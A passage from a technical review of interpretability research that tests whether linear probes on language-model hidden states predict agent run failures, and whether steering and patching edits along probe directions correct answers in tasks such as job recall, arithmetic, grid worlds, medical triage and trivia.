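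Mammen and colleagues ran each agent once per task, so λ is zero and these scores can't separate the task's difficulty from the state of the run. Hidden states can encode a task's subject, which may indicate how hard the task is, and the probabilities of the written tokens contain less information about the subject. Running a probe on the task description, before the agent's first action, would show how much of the 0.06 comes from difficulty.

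*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure* compared attempts at the same task, using ten attempts per task. It probed hidden states at four points in the first ten turns, in two open models working on 500 software tasks. Within tasks, the probes' average AUROC was close to chance (0.5), at 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2. For Laguna, a true value above roughly 0.55 is unlikely, but the test could have missed a weaker signal.

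The baselines in this study were measures of difficulty and length, and none was a logit score. On a larger collection of 80,036 agent runs, a predictor based only on how often other attempts at the same task had failed reached 0.945 when the researchers pooled all tasks. Within tasks it necessarily scored 0.500, because it could not distinguish between attempts at the same task.

The length baseline used the number of tokens so far, its logarithm and the number of turns. With Laguna's tasks pooled, it beat the best probe at all four points, by 0.029 to 0.093. Within tasks, it too was at chance.

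A run's length can also leak its outcome if a study uses that length to decide when to measure. Taking a reading a quarter of the way through a run, for example, requires knowing when the run will end. One published failure detector, which uses the sequence of actions, had an AUROC of 0.630 at the quarter mark but 0.566 after a fixed number of turns that covered a similar stretch of the run.

Signals about the particular run do get stronger as it continues. In runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task score of a classifier that used visible behaviour, such as errors and repetition, rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Failures were also easier to predict in weaker models.

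These scores are too low for deciding whether to stop a run early. The researchers replayed recorded Laguna runs with simulated failure detectors of different quality. Stopping runs early increased the number of solved tasks only once the detector's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. Task difficulty was more useful for deciding where to use the tokens. Starting with the tasks that another model had solved most often relative to the tokens they took produced up to 3.5 times as many solutions as taking the tasks in turn.

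## Does the model use the state that a probe finds?

A probe can read information that has no effect on the model's answer. To test for an effect, researchers change the hidden state while the model runs and see whether the answer changes. In the task about Omar, these edits often change the model's answer from a wrong job to the right one. In arithmetic, a grid world, medical triage and trivia, they mostly fail, although several of those experiments are weak tests of whether the model uses what the probe found.

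### From reading to editing

Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, a and b, which are usually equal, and the model answers YES when b is above zero. A probe may learn to read a, since a predicts the answer just as well. Adding 5 to a changes the probe's reading but not the model's answer. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such a representation epiphenomenal, meaning it is present in the activations but does not affect the output.

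*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) distinguishes weaker and stronger claims about what a network represents. The weakest is that a probe can extract a signal correlated with the state. A stronger claim is that the probe's output follows a change in the input without retraining, such as when a robot's instruction names a blue bowl instead of a red mug. Most of the probes for Omar's job pass this test, because their output changes with the name in the question. The strongest claim is that editing the signal changes what the model does.

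*Steering* makes such an edit by adding a vector to the hidden state:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ d

Here d is a direction of length 1 and α sets the strength. With α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the hidden state. *Patching* replaces the hidden state with one copied from another run at the same layer. Because it replaces the whole state, a successful patch doesn't show which part mattered.

If adding a probe's direction to the activations corrects a model's answer, that is weak evidence that the model uses the state the probe found, unless the experiment includes a control. When a prompt lists six jobs and the model picks a wrong one, any disturbance that makes it switch will sometimes produce the right job by luck. Adding a random vector of the same length measures how often this happens.

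An edit can fail because the probe identified the wrong job or because the layer has little influence on the answer. Using the correct job from the labels as the edit's target rules out the first cause and shows roughly how much this kind of edit can achieve at that layer.

Edits can also spoil right answers:

new accuracy = old accuracy × share of right answers kept + (1 − old accuracy) × share of errors repaired

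If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, an edit that corrects half of its wrong answers but makes 10% of its right answers wrong lowers its accuracy to 86%.

### Repairing the answer about Omar

Ravulapalli and colleagues tested steering on eight models, with six pairs and 256 tokens of code-like filler. For each job, they averaged the hidden states from the training trials in which that job was the correct answer. If the model answers "paint" and the probe's output is "sweep", the steering edit adds the direction from the "paint" average to the "sweep" average, with α = 0.5. If the two agree, the edit does nothing. The method therefore doesn't need the correct label for the trial being edited.

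| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors repaired, probe's job | Errors repaired, random direction | Errors repaired, correct job | Right answers kept, probe's job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% | 67% | 8% | 94% | 93% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32.3% | 69.3% | 65% | 7% | 88% | 79% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7% | 76.0% | 63% | 3% | 96% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 47.2% | 29% | 6% | 54% | 79% |
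| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0% | 41.5% | 31% | 5% | 94% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% | 10% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 88.7% | 90.7% | 38% | 4% | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0% | 89.7% | 52% | 18% | 100% | 94% |

Accuracy rose on all eight models, by an average of 16.8 percentage points (95% interval 6.6 to 28.0). The gain was 43 points on Pythia-1.4B and 0.7 on Qwen2.5-14B, which had few errors to correct. Random directions corrected far fewer errors, so the direction matters as well as the size of the disturbance.

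The correct-job column helps explain the weaker results. On DeepSeek-Coder, even the correct target repaired only 18% of errors, so the edited layer had little effect on the answer. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correct target repaired 94% of errors and the probe's target repaired 31%, which suggests that the probe was the main limit. The edit also made more than a third of that model's right answers wrong.

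Despite these gains, steering is more useful as a test of how the network responds than as a way to improve accuracy. Anyone with the probe could print its answer directly, which would fix every error on which the probe is right.

A second, separately coded implementation gave weaker results. On four Pythia models, editing with the probe's target repaired 25% to 59% of errors, compared with 7% to 14% for a random direction. On four other models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, editing with the probe's target repaired at most 19% of errors, and even the correct target repaired only 13% to 38%. The edit was made at a fixed site in this version but at a layer chosen for each model in the main experiment, so a bad choice of site may explain the poor results.

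Ravulapalli and colleagues also tried writing the name-job pair that the probe found into the prompt again, just before the question. Accuracy rose by an average of 20.5 points across six models, while inserting a wrong job lowered it by 9.6 points. DeepSeek-Coder's accuracy rose from 27.9% to 68.7%, which is puzzling because in the main study the probe found the right job only 21% of the time when tested on each name in turn. The baseline for Qwen2.5-7B also differs between the two experiments, at 76% and 57%, although the stated numbers of pairs and filler tokens are the same. The researchers didn't keep the individual trial records that might explain this.

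### The same edit during training

Ravulapalli and Chadha repeated the steering test on snapshots from pretraining, using directions built from the probe's weights:

| Model | Training step | Errors | Repaired, correct job | Repaired, probe's job | Repaired, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |
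| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 221 | 29 | 18 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8,000 | 214 | 98 | 35 | 7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 143,000 | 182 | 159 | 100 | 15 |

At step 8,000, the edit could already control most of Pythia-1.4B's wrong answers if someone supplied the correct job. That doesn't show that the hidden state contained the correct job, because that label came from outside the model.

When the probe picks the correct job, the two edits are identical, so they have the same result. The gap of 183 repairs at step 8,000 must therefore come from errors where the probe picked a wrong job, which means it did so on at least 183 of the 298 errors. By the end of training, the gap had shrunk to 67.

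Repairs with the probe's target rose from 56 to 174. The probe may have picked the correct job more often, or edits towards the correct job may have worked better when it did. The saved counts can't separate these causes because they don't show whether the probe was right on each error. The edited layer also differs between snapshots.

For Pythia-1.4B, better targets seem more likely to be the main cause. The success rate with the correct job rose only from 80% to 89% after step 8,000, while the probe's accuracy on errors rose from 23% to 83% in the separate trials described earlier. For Pythia-6.9B, the success rate with the correct job rose from 46% to 87%, so the model's response to the edit also changed substantially.

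At training step 8,000, steering towards the job the probe identified lowered Pythia-1.4B's accuracy on all trials from 25.5% to 23.8%. Counting only the errors that steering fixed would have hidden this loss. At the end of training, steering raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%.

### Edits that fail

Okcu and colleagues edited the hidden states of their grid-world agent at up to 12 tokens at the end of its reasoning, then forced it to choose a move. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing a small part of the state with the matching part from another decision never produced the intended move. Replacing the whole 12-token state produced it in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

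Changing the text worked much better than editing activations. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence saying that the agent's second choice was correct. This always switched the move when the agent gave its first choice a probability below 0.7, and switched it in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the move in only 9.6% of all cases. The comparison is uneven, though, because the added sentence states the answer outright, while an activation edit leaves the original prompt and earlier reasoning available to the network.

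Okcu and colleagues chose the site because a classifier there could predict how strongly the agent favoured one move, and they then tried to change which move the agent favoured. This experiment therefore doesn't test whether the agent uses the information about the key, door or position that the probes read.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested a more specific state, the carry in addition. In 234 + 152, nothing carries into the tens column, so an edit that makes the model continue as if there were a carry should change the answer from 386 to 396. Probes could read such carries in two versions of Olmo-3-7B, but adding the probes' directions to the activations did not control the carries correctly.

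Dalton then trained a method to find which part of the hidden state to swap between matched problems. On 64 new pairs, it produced the complete expected answer in 1.6% of cases for one version and 12.5% for the other. Directly patching the eight tokens before the relevant calculation never produced the complete expected answer. The network may spread the carry over several places, it may calculate the digits without a separate carry, or the method may have edited the wrong place. These results don't show which explanation is correct.

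*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that in medical triage, Qwen2.5-7B flagged 65 of the 144 hazardous cases, while a probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The paper describes this as a 53-point gap between knowledge and behaviour, but that figure comes from subtracting a detection rate from an AUROC. The keyword rule used to score the answers also missed many warnings, and a better rule raised the model's measured detection rate from 45% to 73%.

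Their best edit used the average hidden state of detected hazards minus that of missed ones. At the highest strength, it made the model detect 19 of the 79 hazards it had missed, but miss 4 of the 65 it had detected. They didn't test a random direction at that strength. At half the strength, the edit gained 10 detections overall, while a random direction lost 6, so the effect probably doesn't come only from disturbing the hidden state. Their main comparison leaves out the 256 harmless cases, where a general push towards urgency could cause false alarms.

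Basu and colleagues also tested a model built around medical concepts. Editing hazard-related concepts corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but disrupted 25 of 47 detections. Editing random concepts corrected 26 and disrupted 29. Without the random control, the 17 corrections might have looked like a partial success.

*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) reports the most complete failure. The researchers calculated one direction between the average hidden states for right and wrong trivia answers, then added it just before the model began its answer. The edit corrected no wrong answers in any of the seven models, at any of the six strengths tested.

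A single direction for "right" or "wrong" doesn't specify which name or date the model should give. This makes it a very different test from the steering in the task about Omar, which chooses a particular job for each trial. Roy and colleagues report no test of a random direction or of an edit aimed at the correct answer, so there is no sign of how much edits at their site could control. They also report zero corrections when the model sampled its answers at random, which is odd because sampling alone should turn some wrong answers into right ones.

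The same study compared the probes with a simple output score, the probability of the written answer adjusted for length. The output score detected wrong answers better on five of the seven models. On Pythia-6.9B, its AUROC was 0.761, compared with 0.660 for the probe. Unlike the output score, the probe can also give a weaker warning before the answer begins.

### Copying a state out of the reasoning

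*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* reports a more positive result for patching. In its experiments, described earlier, a state copied from the written reasoning counts as *recovering* if it makes the direct answer correct. On new questions from 25 tasks, linear probes distinguished recovering states from failed ones with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-7B.

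The study then built a direction for each question:

d = average of recovering states − 0.5 × average of failed states

It rotated the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point along d, without changing its length, and let the model answer.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Written reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Direction for each question | 85% | 86% |
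| Average of failed states | 9% | 16% |
| Average direction for each task | 46% | 50% |

To build each direction, the researchers had to try many copied states and check the resulting answers against the answer key, so a user could not obtain the 85% and 86% on questions without an answer key. Neither an average direction for the whole task nor a model trained to predict the direction from the direct prompt gave any gain.

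The study suggests that the directions start the calculation each question needs. On arithmetic tasks, the edited model writes out short steps before its answer. But for a YES-or-NO question, the recovering states may just be those that lead to the correct word. Averaging over a task would then mix directions towards YES with directions towards NO, which could explain why the shared direction fails.

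A successful patch shows that the copied state can lead to the right answer in a new run. But the original reasoning may not have relied on that state, and sometimes ended in a wrong answer.

### Effects that a probe can miss

The model may also use information that a linear probe can't read. For example, later layers can multiply two features, which a linear probe can't do, as the Othello labels showed.

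*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies *function vectors*, which make a model perform a task when added to its hidden state. On one Llama model, a function vector for naming a word's first letter scored 0.960, while the logit lens scored 0.047. A trained probe might have done better, because the logit lens reads a state only through the model's own output matrix. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), by contrast, finds that the logit lens strongly predicts where steering works.

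Nadaf's experiments come closer to testing probes, because steering sometimes worked where even a two-layer probe failed. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites these results as the reverse of its own problem, in which probes can detect medical errors that fixed edits don't correct. Successful steering without decodability shows that later layers respond to an added vector, but not that the original hidden state already contained it.

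### What a successful edit shows

An edit that beats its controls shows that changing this layer in this direction can change the answer. It doesn't follow that the unmodified model uses the direction. Suppose the model's score for YES is

b + 10 × max(0, a − 2)

and a is always −1 or +1 in ordinary runs. The second term is then always zero, so a has no effect. Adding 4 to a raises the score by at least 10 and may change the answer, but only because the edit moved a outside its usual range.

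When steering corrects the model's answer about Omar, the researcher has used a probe to read "sweep" from the hidden state and then added a direction for "sweep" back into that state. The information reaches the answer through the probe, a route the unmodified model doesn't have. The added direction may also raise the score of "sweep" directly, without restoring the link between Omar and his job.

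A better test of whether the model ordinarily uses the state would be to remove the probe's direction on trials the model gets right and check whether those answers become wrong. Swapping hidden states between real prompts that differ in one fact, as in the list-position experiments described earlier, would also keep the edited activations closer to the model's usual range.

Ravulapalli and colleagues also measured how strongly the output responds to a very small change along the direction for the pairing. The response was no weaker on wrong trials than on right ones, which counts against the idea that the output becomes insensitive to the pairing when the model makes a mistake. They have not found what does cause the mistakes.
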